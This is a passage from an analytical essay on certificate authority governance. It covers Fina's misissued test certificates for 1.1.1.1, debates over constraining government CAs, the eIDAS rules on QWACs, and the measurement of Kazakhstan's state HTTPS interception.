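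The CPS contradicted itself. Peter Cooper Jr., a commenter on the bug, asked how section 9.17 could allow these certificates when section 1.1.2 committed Fina to following the Baseline Requirements. Mozilla had marked that commitment as "Verified" when it reviewed an earlier version of the CPS, but this could only confirm that the document contained the statement.

Fina replied that it reviewed the CPS at least once a year and that internal and external auditors examined it in full every year. If so, at least six external audits took place while the paragraph was in force. *Audit Attestation FINA* (2018), from the German auditor TÜViT, predates the paragraph. Bureau Veritas' *Audit Attestation for Financijska agencija* (2020) found "no critical non-conformities" in Fina's qualified services, which have a special status under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic signatures and related services.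 The certificates for 1.1.1.1 were not qualified, so this attestation is only indirect evidence of how closely anyone had read the rules for them.

Fina's *Legislation, Documents and Conformance Certificates* dates the last regular attestation before the discovery to 23 June 2025. Fina had signed eight of the 12 certificates by then. The auditor was probably Bureau Veritas again, since the attestation's reference number has the same form as the one on Bureau Veritas' *Standard Audit Attestation for HALCOM d.d* (2026), for another client. No auditor seems to have objected to the test certificates, since Fina dates its discovery of the violation to 4 September 2025.

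Fina's internal checks couldn't have found the test certificates either, because staff sampled only customers' certificates, leaving out the test ones "by oversight". By contrast, a random sample would have given CNNIC's staff a small chance of finding the MCS intermediate.

The checks on customers' certificates also look weak. Some of the faulty names Wayne found, such as "instapay. paba.hr", appear to belong to real services rather than tests. Either the sample didn't include these certificates or the people checking it didn't recognise the faults.

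Fina blamed staff turnover and poor training for its incomplete procedures. The procedures didn't specify which names and addresses staff could enter in a test certificate, or how soon they had to revoke it. Turnover may explain why nobody filled these gaps, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a paragraph incomplete through six years of annual reviews.

### The ETSI defence and the missing software checks

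Perincic also defended the paragraph itself, writing that Fina had based it on the section regulating test certificates (6.9.2) in ETSI EN 319 411-1, the European standard for CAs.

Even if the standard permits test certificates, that doesn't entitle a CA to put somebody else's address in one. As Zhang pointed out, Fina's own certificate policy and the Baseline Requirements both required Fina to verify the applicant's right to every IP address. Fina could have run the same test with its own address. It largely abandoned the defence in November 2025 with version 1.13 of its CPS, which treats every certificate as issued to a subscriber and so removes the separate category for tests.

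Another commenter's question revealed that Fina had also been issuing certificates without linting them, which means checking them for technical errors with a program called a linter. Mozilla had asked Fina for test results from two linters years earlier, and the Baseline Requirements now called for linting before signing. Fina explained that its software could release a precertificate (the version a CA sends to the logs) only after signing it. Because checking a signed precertificate might not fully satisfy the rule, Fina had decided to wait for new software, due in the second quarter of 2026, and ran no automatic checks in the meantime.

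This was an odd way to follow a rule, since even a late check would have let Fina stop a faulty certificate before issuing it to a customer. Daniel McCarney, another commenter, noted that CAs issuing over 10 million certificates a day managed to lint them. After outsiders pressed the point, Fina set up checks of its signed precertificates by mid-December 2025.

Linting would have caught the private addresses, spaces and underscore. It can't verify who controls 1.1.1.1, which is a well-formed public address. It should still have stopped some of the 12 certificates, because they also contained names without a top-level domain, including "ssltest5" and "test6".

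A name constraint like the French one might not have stopped these certificates. Under the standard rules for certificates, a limit on domain names doesn't apply to IP addresses, so a constraint that allowed only .hr domains would also have to exclude IP addresses explicitly.

### A new auditor by public tender

At 21:27 UTC on 3 September, nine hours after Cloudflare first notified it, Microsoft said it was blocking the certificates through its quick-revocation mechanism. Fina revoked the three valid certificates for 1.1.1.1, and the Oracle one, early the next morning. It gave the reason as "cessation of operation", the code the French treasury had used. Kunz objected that Fina should have used the code for certificates whose validation should not be relied on, since it had never done any validation.

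Fina stopped issuing test certificates that morning and informed the Croatian body that supervises trust services under eIDAS. The supervisor asked for more information on 10 September. On 16 September it approved the measures Fina had proposed and asked for an accredited auditor that had never audited Fina to carry out a new eIDAS assessment as soon as possible.

This was a sensible demand, because the previous auditors would have had to judge their own work. But as a state-owned agency, Fina had to choose the new auditor under the public procurement law, and many of the auditors it approached said they were fully booked. Fina didn't sign a contract with TayllorCox, a Prague firm, until December.

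TayllorCox examined Fina's documents from 15 to 19 December and began its on-site audit on 12 January 2026. Fina received the full report and a shorter attestation letter on 10 February, nearly five months after the supervisor's request. It sent the report to the supervisor the next day, and the letter to Microsoft. Fina's website dates the letter 2 February.

In its updates on the bug, Fina lists the audit as "Completed", which means only that it took place. The updates include no findings from TayllorCox or from the internal audit that Fina had finished in December. Outsiders most needed to know whether a new auditor had found faults that the earlier ones had missed, and they can't learn this from the updates.

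Ben Wilson, by then at Mozilla, had trouble getting answers too. He asked Fina exactly how it had issued test certificates before the incident, including who approved them and how staff chose the names. He also asked what it had changed since. More than a month later, Fina answered only the second question, with a table of corrective measures. Mozilla had little leverage because Fina had never been in its root program. In March 2026, another commenter reminded Fina that it owed weekly updates and invited it to submit a closure report.

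Microsoft had far more leverage, but it doesn't appear to have announced any sanction against Fina's root. It could have avoided breaking existing websites by setting a cut-off date for new certificates, as it had for several roots belonging to Entrust, a commercial CA (Microsoft, 2025), and as Mozilla had for CNNIC. Microsoft normally makes removals on its own initiative in its February and August releases, so TayllorCox's letter probably arrived too late to influence the February 2026 release.

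Fina has also published the profile of a newer intermediate, Fina RDC 2025. Its only listed purposes are email protection and client authentication, so it shouldn't be able to sign certificates for websites, though nothing links this limit to the incident. Fina still describes itself as a qualified provider, and the EU's duty on browsers depends on that status. Fina's website shows TayllorCox's attestation below the one from June 2025, which came ten weeks before Zhang's email.

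## Whether government authorities should be restricted as a class

Browser makers limited the French and Indian roots only after false certificates issued under them were found. In May 2015, six weeks after Mozilla penalised CNNIC, Gervase Markham asked Mozilla's policy forum whether Mozilla should limit every government CA in advance to the domains of its own territory. Microsoft had recently mentioned such a rule to the CA/Browser Forum, though a confidentiality agreement covered the details, and Markham wanted Mozilla to have a position before Microsoft announced anything.

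He asked whether and how the security analysis of government CAs, as a class, differs from that of commercial CAs, and, if it does, whether name constraints on government CAs would make things better. He ruled out any discussion of whether particular governments deserved trust.

Firefox then accepted ten CAs that met at least one definition of "governmental". Their audits gave little reason to single them out, so the case for a special rule had to rest on how governments behave. Other parts of their own governments audited ANSSI and Turkey's Kamu SM, and independent auditors examined the other eight. Four of those eight hadn't yet provided an audit against the Baseline Requirements, but Markham noted that some commercial CAs hadn't either.

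### Whether governments fear removal

Eric Mill, an American federal employee speaking for himself, argued that governments don't respond to the pressures that make companies follow the rules. Removal from the root store ends a commercial CA's certificate business, and customers may sue its owners. A government may find removal only an inconvenience, because it can get its root onto the country's computers by other means or favour whichever browser maker cooperates.

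Matt Palmer saw no difference between government and commercial CAs, because browser makers can impose the same sanction on both. Markham replied that the sanction affects them differently. He gave the example of the Brazilian government's CA, which had failed to meet Mozilla's requirements and didn't seem to mind much, whereas a company would have lost business.

Sleevi thought governments cared a lot about inclusion. He cited DigiNotar, whose removal in 2011 took longer because the Dutch government had built critical services on its certificates. He also mentioned South Korea, where reliance on a national encryption method had kept people from using improvements available elsewhere. If a government insisted on a root that browsers rejected, he expected its citizens to blame the government.

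The Dutch case supports both sides. The government badly wanted its certificates to keep working, but browser makers hesitated because public services depended on them. Brian Smith argued that such hesitation would be common because governments would secure essential services with their own certificates, leaving browser makers unable to credibly threaten to remove their roots. He expected government CAs to break the rules more often and browser makers to punish them less.

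Smith admitted that he was speculating, and Sleevi objected that removing a large commercial CA would disrupt daily life far more, since people pay taxes once a year but shop and send email constantly. Sleevi did accept Smith's point that some government CAs couldn't comply with new rules until a legislature had approved the money. ANSSI's slow progress after 2013 was an example. But a small company with thin margins may have the same problem, and Sleevi wanted Mozilla to remove both.

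Whether a CA fears removal probably depends more on its customers than on its owner. CNNIC and Fina are both linked to a state. CNNIC sold certificates to the public and protested at once when Google acted, while Fina, for which certificates are a sideline, left its application to Mozilla unfinished for years. Mill's argument is strongest for a ministry that issues certificates only to itself.

### Whether a state needs its own authority

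Peter Kurrasch, another participant, described the danger in terms of motive, means and opportunity. Governments may want to control what their citizens read, they often control the networks, and a CA of their own lets them sign false certificates. Markham agreed that governments generally have the means and the opportunity to intercept their citizens' traffic, whereas most commercial CAs can't get between a user and a website.

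The obvious reply is that a government can order a private CA to sign. David Ross concluded that Mozilla should confine every CA to the jurisdictions where it was registered and had permission to operate. Markham called this "wildly impractical", but he took the premise seriously and gave three reasons why an order to a company isn't equivalent to owning a CA:

- Some governments have no legal power to compel a company to sign in secret.
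- Most governments have no commercial CA within their borders to compel.
- A company can sometimes resist by arguing that discovery would destroy its business.

These are good reasons, but they apply unevenly. Under a rule that restricts only government CAs, a state with many private CAs and secret courts would keep most of its power, while a state with neither would lose much more. The rule would therefore reduce the number of possible attackers but do little about some of the most capable ones.

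### The difficulty of drawing the line

Sleevi also argued that nobody could define the class. LuxTrust was a partnership between Luxembourg's government and private financial firms. Certinomis relied on the French post office to check identities. Verizon, an American telephone company, ran a CA while suspected of helping American intelligence. He asked whether a CA would still count as independent if its first investor had been In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests for the CIA.

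Mill's answer was to restrict only the clear cases, such as a publicly funded CA that calls itself governmental and intends to serve government bodies. If Mozilla wasn't willing to accept a doubtful CA without constraints, it could reject the application. Markham likewise thought the difficulty of defining a government CA was real but did not rule out restrictions.

A rule written this way would be workable and would cover ANSSI and India's NIC, but it would miss much of the trouble. CNNIC was a contested case, as Mill acknowledged, and Fina is a state-owned agency that also serves ordinary customers. To cover those two, Mozilla would have needed the broader definition that Sleevi thought impossible.

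Sleevi then reviewed the policies and application records of Markham's ten CAs to see whom they served. The table also gives his assessment of their audits.

| CA | Whom it served | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| CATCert, Catalonia | Public sector, companies and individuals | None against the Baseline Requirements |
| ANSSI, France | Government and administrative bodies | Old, and doubtful as to the auditor |
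| Certizen, Hong Kong | Government and online commerce, in Asia generally | None against the Baseline Requirements |
| Government of Japan | Mostly sites under .go.jp | None against the Baseline Requirements |
| ACCV, Spain | Citizens and local companies | Adequate |
| GRCA, Taiwan | Not only government sites | None against the Baseline Requirements |
| PKIoverheid, Netherlands | Government and businesses, through other CAs | Adequate |
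| Kamu SM, Turkey | No stated limit to government | Auditor possibly unqualified |
| HARICA, Greece | Academic institutions, within its own name constraint | Adequate |
| CNNIC, China | Public, companies and government | Adequate |

Only HARICA kept to a defined set of names, though the Japanese government nearly did. Sleevi's evidence suggested that few government CAs matched Mill's picture of a typical one, which wanted certificates for its own sites and would lose nothing from a constraint. Many government CAs existed because governments wanted to set their own standards for identity checks and electronic signatures, including those used by businesses.

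### A state's own sites or a whole country

Markham proposed limiting government authorities to their country's domain, such as .in for India. Mill and Kurt Roeckx preferred limiting them to the state's own sites, such as .gov.in. Markham hadn't expected anyone to accept the narrower limit but reject the wider one, but the narrower limit would also protect private sites under .in from certificates wrongly issued by the government's authority.

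Like the French root's limit to .fr, the wider limit leaves the country's own banks and newspapers exposed. Roeckx asked why it should be acceptable for a government to abuse its CA against sites in its own country. With the narrower limit, the CA could impersonate only sites the government already controls.

CNNIC runs the .cn registry and so already has power over .cn names, which could justify letting its CA issue certificates for all of them. But Sleevi pointed out that Kamu SM doesn't control .tr, and the South African Post Office, another applicant to Mozilla, doesn't run its national registry. In these cases, limiting the CA to its country's domain still gives it power over names that its operator doesn't otherwise have.

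Sleevi (2015) also objected to the wider limit on political grounds, arguing that tying CAs to countries would bring national boundaries into the web's system of trust. He later explained that some governments already require businesses to use approved CAs for certain work, such as handling taxpayers' information in India. If browsers accepted those CAs only under .in, he argued, a business that had to use one would also have to take an .in address, which would give the Indian state more power over it.

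Mill hadn't considered this and said it made sense, but he and Markham both asked what stopped a government from requiring local domain names anyway. Nothing does, and browser makers can only avoid giving companies another reason to switch to those names. That is a modest argument against the wider limit and no argument against the narrower one. As Mill said, a ministry confined to .gov.in could still buy certificates from a private CA, and no one else would have fewer choices.

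The narrower limit has practical problems. Some countries have no equivalent of .gov.in, and Roeckx suggested that their governments could set one aside. In the United States, federal, state and local governments share .gov, so a federal CA limited to that domain could still sign for a city's website. According to a Mozilla draft, most government CAs said they needed to issue for .com, and even those that accepted constraints wanted .org or .edu, so voluntary limits would achieve little.

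### The price of a constraint

Root programs may also be tempted to relax their other rules for CAs limited to certain domains. In *Name Constraints* (Barnes 2015), an earlier discussion about limiting CAs more generally, Mill suggested easier audits for CAs confined to closed domains such as .gov. Sleevi opposed lighter rules for limited CAs because the owner of a site under a national domain needs security as much as the owner of a .com site does. He and Jeremy Rowley also feared that limits would keep small CAs from growing, because a CA that wanted to serve more domains would have to wait about a month for approval and then 12 to 18 months for the change to reach other software.

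In May Peter Bowen proposed a rule that avoided defining "government CA". Every CA would either get a standard audit against the Baseline Requirements from a qualified auditor or accept a name constraint. Sleevi objected that this would let any CA choose weaker supervision. An American CA could ask to be limited to .com and avoid the standard audit, although .com includes a huge share of the web. A Turkish company that had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compliance might also have to compete under .tr with a government CA that hadn't.

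This objection is convincing against a limit to .com or .tr, but weaker against a limit to .gov.in, where the government would mostly be risking the security of its own sites. People who use those sites to pay taxes would still bear some of the risk, so even a tight limit doesn't make the audit pointless.

### No evidence on failure rates

Markham's first question was partly empirical, but nobody in the thread compared how often government and commercial CAs fail. Smith expected more failures from governments, while Bowen thought a badly run private CA was just as dangerous. Neither gave figures, and the facts in the thread don't show that either type fails more often.

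There were too few cases to settle whether government CAs should be restricted as a class. Interception devices had made false certificates under the roots of two of Markham's ten CAs, ANSSI and CNNIC. If the ten were a random sample of government CAs, two failures would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 56% for the share that fail in this way. The sample wasn't random, however, because these failures were part of the reason for the debate. Two commercial CAs, Trustwave and TurkTrust, had also issued intermediates that ended up in such devices, but comparing failure rates would require knowing how many commercial CAs hadn't.

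The comparison also depends on the measure used. CNNIC had only a few hundred known certificates, so one failure gives it a very high failure rate per certificate but an ordinary rate per CA. A fair study would also have to allow for undetected failures, which may be the most serious ones if a government is behind them.

Good audits also did not identify the safer CAs in Sleevi's table. The four with adequate audits included CNNIC and PKIoverheid, which had supervised DigiNotar.

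### How the debate ended

On 31 May Bowen complained that the forum had spent almost 50 messages on government CAs and hardly mentioned the far more numerous private ones. He wanted Mozilla to make every CA disclose all the intermediates beneath its root and prove through audits that each one followed the rules. Markham's last message, on 11 June, repeated that a government CA might not care about being removed, in which case removal would hurt only Mozilla and its users.

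The next day Tom Ritter posted Microsoft's new rules, which were now public, and Bowen confirmed that only the draft had been confidential. Markham had hoped to settle the question for good and write down the reasons, but the thread ends there without a decision, a consensus or a document.

Mozilla later focused on a CA's conduct and connections. In January, Kathleen Wilson (2023) asked for comments on a list of reasons for refusing a CA, in *DRAFT: Root Inclusion Considerations*. The warning signs included an owner or funder, governmental or private, that also backed a supplier of surveillance software, and the use of a shell company to hide a link to a government. These tests avoid much of the 2015 argument over definitions because they also apply to private firms.

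One proposed criterion, concerning CAs that couldn't contract with an American company, came closer to a rule about particular states. John Han, a participant, asked whether this let the American government decide which CAs Firefox accepted. Kurt Seifried answered that it did for a CA under American sanctions, and added that the main users of the shared CA database were all American. A government can therefore shut some foreign CAs out of the major browsers without any technical finding against them.

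### The rules in 2026

Microsoft has the clearest special rule for governments. It resembles Bowen's proposal in that it limits a government CA to government domains only if the CA relies on an equivalent audit. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Program Requirements* leave the list of those domains to each CA's contract. Other kinds of certificate, such as those for email, must stay within the country codes over which the state is sovereign.

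The limit is therefore a condition of using the easier audit rather than a judgement about state ownership, so a state-owned CA with ETSI audits, such as Fina, is presumably exempt. Microsoft (2026) scheduled a revised policy for 15 April, with new root requirements from 1 July, so the details may have changed.

Mozilla has no such exception, as it told India's regulator. Mozilla's root policy covers certificates based on what they can technically do, regardless of who owns the CA. The additional audit reports due from July 2027 will cover both private and government CAs.

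Google takes a similar approach. The main changes listed in the February 2026 version of its *Chrome Root Program Policy* (2026) include a cap on the number of roots per CA and a requirement that existing CAs support automation, and none depends on who owns the CA. In July 2025 Google dropped rules that duplicated those of the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programs share. The CCADB policy requires a CA to disclose a new intermediate within seven days and before the intermediate's holder issues any publicly trusted certificates. This is close to what Bowen wanted in 2015, although it still relies on the CA to report the intermediate, which CNNIC had failed to do.

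In 2025, Chrome decided to stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a company part-owned by the Taiwanese state, much as Mozilla had done with CNNIC. Mozilla's draft had listed Chunghwa as a public corporation, separately from the Taiwanese government's own root, so a rule for government CAs could easily have failed to cover it. Limiting Chunghwa to .tw domains would have been a poor substitute, because the company could have gone on issuing certificates for Taiwanese sites.

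### Kamu SM and the widening of a limit

Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* lists extra restrictions on accepted roots. Its only name constraint applies to Kamu SM, a state-owned CA that Turkey's scientific research council founded under the country's electronic signature law. When Kamu SM applied to add a new root, its auditor was still the Turkish communications regulator.

Kamu SM offered to accept a limit because it expected to serve only public institutions. Kathleen Wilson asked Mozilla's engineers to restrict the root to nine groups of domain names under .tr, including gov.tr, mil.tr and edu.tr. One engineer thought this was the first time Mozilla had set such a limit when admitting a root. The result was close to what Mill and Roeckx had wanted.

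In 2018 Kamu SM replaced its government auditor with an outside one, so under Bowen's rule it would no longer have needed a constraint. Four years later it asked Mozilla to widen its constraint to all of .tr, and Ben Wilson (2022) opened a three-week public discussion in *KamuSM request to Expand to .tr ccTLD*. Melis Şimşek of Kamu SM said that a new Turkish regulation allowed it to serve private companies in some areas. She added that, to the best of her knowledge, neither Mozilla's policy nor the Baseline Requirements specifically restricted government CAs.

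Palmer asked why Mozilla had imposed the original limit, and nobody objected to changing it. Wilson closed the discussion on 28 November and recommended approval. By April 2026 the limit on Mozilla's list was *.tr.

Firefox would now accept a false Kamu SM certificate for a bank or newspaper under com.tr, which it would have rejected under the old limit. Nobody in the discussion mentioned this. Mill had argued in March 2015 that constraints would add useful friction when a CA wanted to expand. In this case, the friction was a delay of less than four weeks and one question about the history. The decision may come up again, because TÜV NORD's *Audit Attestation Kamu SM* (2025) covers a ceremony for a Kamu SM root key, and a limit Mozilla codes for one root doesn't automatically extend to another.

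## Laws that limit a browser's power to refuse state-backed certificates

Google and Mozilla restricted the French, Indian and Chinese CAs by changing their own software, which required no one's permission. A root program can't fine a ministry or give it orders, so its only sanction is to stop trusting a CA's signatures. Two public authorities have tried to limit the freedom to do so. The European Union passed a law on which certificates browsers must recognise, and Kazakhstan told its people to install a government root certificate themselves.

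### Qualified certificates and national supervisors

The EU's eIDAS law of 2014 created a class of "qualified" providers of electronic signatures, timestamps and website certificates. Websites can choose whether to use a qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the person or organisation behind a site as well as its domain. In a comment in Firefox's source code, Mozilla describes a QWAC as essentially the EU's version of an extended validation (EV) certificate.

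A provider gets qualified status from the supervisory body of its member state. The supervisor reads reports from outside auditors, can do its own audits, and can withdraw the status. A national trusted list records the status, and the rest of the Union relies on that list. The lists therefore work much like a root store to which up to 27 supervisors can add providers.

A root program also reads audit reports, but it then judges the CA itself. Under eIDAS, the supervisor makes that judgement for everyone, so its independence matters a great deal. The European Union requires supervisors of its digital identity wallets to work in an "effective, efficient and independent manner", but the parallel sentence about supervisors of certificate providers mentions only powers and resources. The article containing that sentence also does not stop a state from supervising a provider it owns, as Croatia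 does with Fina.

### What a browser must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) rewrote Article 45 of the eIDAS law and added Article 45a. Under Article 45, qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) "shall be recognised by providers of web-browsers", who must also display the owner's identity "in a user-friendly manner". Providers must also ensure support for QWACs and interoperability with them, but small companies are exempt from this last requirement during their first five years in the browser business.

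Article 45 also exempts QWACs from "any mandatory requirements other than the requirements laid down in paragraph 1". Those requirements are in an annex to the law, and providers meet them by following standards that the European Commission chooses. Read literally, this would stop a browser maker from adding its own conditions, such as public logging.

Article 45a bars browser makers from "any measures contrary to their obligations", with one exception for suspected breaches. It works like this:

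1. The browser maker must have "substantiated concerns related to security breaches or the loss of integrity" of a certificate or set of certificates that it can identify.
2. It may then take precautionary measures against those certificates. It doesn't need prior approval.
3. It must notify four parties in writing, without undue delay: the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's holder and the provider that issued it. The notice has to describe both the concerns and the measures.
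4. The supervisor acknowledges the notice and investigates.
5. If the investigation doesn't end with the certificate losing its qualified status, the supervisor "shall request that provider to put an end to the precautionary measures". ("Provider" here means the browser maker.)

The browser maker acts first, so Google could still block a false certificate within hours, as it did in 2013. But the supervisor makes the final decision on whether the block was justified, and Article 45a sets no deadline for it. This can take months. Fina's supervisor, for example, waited nearly five months for a new audit report. The article also leaves open what happens if the browser maker refuses the supervisor's request to lift the block.

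The exception fits some of the earlier sanctions poorly. Blocking the French treasury's intermediate certificate would qualify easily, because the certificate was known and had been misused. But Mozilla's main penalty for CNNIC was to refuse every certificate that CNNIC issued from then on. Nobody could have identified those certificates in advance, and Mozilla refused them because it had lost confidence in CNNIC, not because any of them was faulty. A browser maker that wanted to treat a QWAC provider this way would probably have to persuade the supervisor to withdraw the provider's status.

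### The dispute over "recognised"

The dispute over the new law was about what browsers must do to recognize a QWAC. If a browser had to accept one as proof of the key that encrypts a connection, any provider approved by any member state could vouch for a false key for any website, and browser makers couldn't remove a provider they distrusted. A state that wanted to intercept traffic would need only a cooperative provider and a supervisor that didn't intervene. If recognition covers only displaying the owner's name, a false QWAC can mislead people about who runs a site but doesn't expose their traffic.

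In October 2020, before the revision of eIDAS began, Mozilla objected to any reading of the law that tied QWACs to the certificates used for encryption, arguing that this would weaken users' security and conflict with the law's own provisions. *Can we agree on the facts about QWACs?*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, read the later draft as requiring browsers to accept QWACs from CAs approved by member states. Its author, who also dealt with the proposal in his job, complained that much of the debate took place in private or by press release.

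Days before the final text appeared, the Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) made a more careful criticism, calling the draft ambiguous and warning that it could undermine trust in browsers. It also pointed out that browsers' existing requirements for CAs were in some respects stricter than those in Article 45. The ban on extra requirements could therefore prevent browsers from demanding more than the EU's standard.

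Some objections were about engineering. CCADB's *Qualified Website Authentication Certificates Interoperability* collects the concerns of Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Vivaldi, which expected one proposed format for QWACs to work badly with existing software.

Supporters rejected much of this. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) describes open letters from security researchers and browser makers, and a response from other stakeholders who called the arguments disinformation and stressed the law's benefits. The official case, set out in the law's preamble, is that users will have a high level of confidence in who is behind a website, and that this will help online trade. There is also a decent democratic argument for the law, since a handful of mostly American companies otherwise decide which European CAs are of any use.

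The accusation of disinformation was unfair, because Article 45a does forbid browser makers to act against their duty to recognize certificates, and Article 45 doesn't define that duty. But critics who treated interception as certain also went beyond the text, which could be read as a rule about displaying names.

### What the final text conceded

The preamble to the 2024 regulation supports the narrower reading. Under Recital 65, recognizing a QWAC means not denying its authenticity when it is used only to confirm who owns the domain. The recital adds that this duty "does not affect the freedom of providers of web-browsers" to secure connections, authenticate domains and encrypt traffic in whatever way "they consider to be the most appropriate". If this reading holds, browser makers can still remove a CA from their root stores and refuse to encrypt connections with its certificates.

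A recital only helps courts interpret a law and can't override its articles, which contain no such freedom. inza.blog's *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023) shows that negotiators had agreed almost the same wording for the ban on contrary measures by mid-November 2023. Recital 65 also reserves precautionary measures for "exceptional circumstances" and keeps the duty to recognise QWACs according to the national lists.

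The Commission had until 21 May 2025 to name the technical standards for putting these rules into practice. According to Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen*, a Norwegian page that tracks the measure, it did not publish a draft until 4 September, and it took comments until 2 October. In its comments, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, said that QWAC providers should not be required to join a browser's root program. It also suggested logging QWACs publicly, but only once Europe had its own logs and standards for them.

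The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) followed on 16 December, nearly seven months late. It repeats the language about browser makers' freedom, which is good evidence that the Commission accepts the narrow reading. For browsers, it names a specification from ETSI (2025) that offers two kinds of QWAC.

With a 1-QWAC, the website uses one certificate both to encrypt the connection and to show its owner's identity. The provider has to satisfy the browser maker's rules as well as the EU's. With a 2-QWAC, the website has two certificates. The browser first makes an encrypted connection using an ordinary certificate, which it checks against its own root store. The site also sends the address of a file, signed with the QWAC's private key, that lists the owner's ordinary certificates. The browser checks that the certificate in use is on that list and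 that the QWAC's provider is on an EU trusted list, and can then show the owner's name.

A false 2-QWAC for a bank doesn't let its holder read the bank's traffic, because the browser still requires an ordinary certificate from a CA in its root store. This addresses the worst fear of 2021–2023. Bitkom also got most of what it wanted, since a provider can issue 2-QWACs without joining any root program.

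Website owners bear much of the burden. Ristić (2025), in *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*, calls the first method straightforward and the second complicated, because the second requires a site to have extra certificates and keep the signed file up to date. He suspects that ETSI included the second method because many QWAC providers aren't publicly trusted CAs and neither they nor the root programs want to change that.

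A false 2-QWAC may also leave no public record, because Chrome's logging rule applies only to the certificates that encrypt connections. Outsiders discovered Fina's test certificates only because Fina had logged them.

### Browser support in late 2026

The Commission's regulation applies from 6 January 2027, which gives providers a year to get audited against the new standards, but browser makers have mostly not waited. Mozilla's *qwacs ui for focus* records that it added QWAC display to Focus, its privacy browser, in version 150. *Enable QWACs by default on desktop* then turned the feature on for all desktop users of Firefox 153. According to the proposed release note, Firefox verifies and displays QWACs "in accordance with eIDAS regulations".

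Google has built at least part of the support for 2-QWACs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Chromium's *qwac_web_contents_observer.cc* contains code that fetches the signed file for a 2-QWAC, but this doesn't establish that Chrome shows the owner's name by default.

The EU and the browser makers have avoided a conflict for now because the browsers show the names and keep control of the encryption. This arrangement is less stable than it appears because it depends on a recital and a technical standard. The Commission has said it will review its regulation and update it if necessary, and it could choose a different standard without changing Article 45.

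### Kazakhstan's root certificate

In November 2015, Kazakhstan amended its communications law to make internet providers use a "national security certificate" for traffic to and from other countries, so that the government could decrypt that traffic. The largest provider, state-owned Kazakhtelecom, announced that it would comply, but dropped the plan after several organisations sued.

At about the same time, the government asked Mozilla to include a Kazakh root in Firefox. This request was the only point at which an audit mattered. Mozilla refused it because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared the government would use the root for interception.

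On 17 July 2019 Kazakhstan's government had internet providers tell their customers to install a different root certificate, Qaznet Trust Network, on every device. One provider cited the communications law in a text message and warned that people without the certificate would have trouble reaching some sites.

Browsers let users add roots manually, as employers do on their own computers. Once someone had installed the Qaznet root, a device on Kazakhtelecom's network could sign a certificate for google.com and the browser would accept it. Key pinning and Certificate Transparency don't prevent this kind of interception. People were able to leave the root uninstalled, but most of the targeted sites required browsers to connect securely, so those people couldn't click past the certificate warning and in practice lost access to those sites.

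### Measuring the 2019 interception

*Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest account. The researchers did most of their testing from outside the country to avoid putting anyone there at legal risk.

The team started with a tool called Hyperquack, which connects to an ordinary web server and asks for a site that the server doesn't host, such as facebook.com. The server should answer with its usual certificate and an error. A different certificate means that something between the tool and the server has interfered. On 20 July the team tested 82 Kazakh servers and received certificates signed under the Qaznet root when connecting to six of them. Two of 52 measurement probes inside the country also received Qaznet certificates, while tests from two rented servers there found no interference.

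These tests showed that interception occurred only when a connection crossed a particular part of Kazakhtelecom's network and named a targeted site in its unencrypted opening message. The server also needed a certificate that browsers trusted, though not necessarily one for the named site. The connection could run in either direction, so the researchers could trigger interception from North America.

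They found over 200,000 reachable servers in Kazakhstan, of which 6,736 had a trusted certificate. On 22 July they asked each of these for facebook.com and google.com:

| Where the test came from | Servers with a false certificate | Share of 6,736 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 459 | about 7% |
| A rented server in Kazakhstan | 1,598 | about 24% |

The shares differ because traffic from the two places took different routes. They are shares of servers rather than people, so they don't measure the proportion of Kazakhs under surveillance.

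To find the device, the team sent packets that could travel only a limited number of steps through the network, and raised the limit until a false certificate came back. In 95% of cases the interception happened between the same few addresses at Kazakhtelecom.

The researchers also tested the 10,000 most popular domains, and 37 triggered interception. Google owned 20 of them, Facebook seven and the Russian company Mail.Ru seven, and the rest were Twitter and two smaller sites. Because the list was mostly email, messaging and social media, the researchers concluded that the interception looked much more like surveillance than the protection against fraud, hacking and illegal content that the government had described.

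From 23 July they repeated the test every ten minutes. While the device was active, it affected a median of 340 servers. It stopped on 26 July, resumed four days later with changes to its certificates, and stopped permanently on 7 August, 21 days after it started. This pattern suggests the operators were still adjusting it.

The researchers couldn't measure how many people had installed the root. They asked some of the targeted companies, but none could share figures. The researchers' statement that the interception could have exposed the data of "many thousands of users" is therefore plausible but unconfirmed by any measurement.

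### Blocks and replacement roots

On 21 August 2019, Mozilla and Google blocked the Qaznet root, even for users who had installed it themselves. Apple did the same, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The interception had ended two weeks earlier, so the block mainly protected people against a second attempt with the same root. The government called the programme a successful pilot and said it might return. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* noted that the president had halted the rollout but the law behind it hadn't changed.

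In December 2020, during what Kazakhstan's government called a cybersecurity exercise in the capital, people again received text messages about installing a certificate, this time for a new root. *Kazakhstan*, a report by OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, quotes an official's explanation that about 70% of traffic was encrypted and that, without interception, the authorities could not see the prohibited content they had to block.

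OONI's volunteers continued to encounter interception between 2021 and 2024, on at least 19 networks and for at least 14 domains. Most of the domains were news sites, many of them Russian, which fits the official's talk of blocking better than the 2019 targets did. But OONI tests a fixed list of sites, so the two sets of targets aren't directly comparable.

The roots behind these certificates were on Mozilla's blocklist, so Firefox rejected the certificates. OONI found at least seven roots with the same name and suspected that the government had made a batch in February 2020 so that it could switch to another whenever browsers blocked one. A new root gets around a blocklist, but people have to install it first.

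The operators also mismanaged their intermediate certificates. Each lasted only 75 days, and OONI found none that was valid between November 2021 and August 2023. During that period, even people who had installed the root certificate as the government instructed would have seen errors on the intercepted sites.

Audits could not have prevented this, because they help browser makers decide whether to trust a CA on their users' behalf, and here the government bypassed browser makers and dealt directly with users. The system was also designed to sign false certificates for Google, so even a perfect audit would have shown that the operators guarded their keys and followed their procedures while reading people's email.

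### Binding the browser or the user

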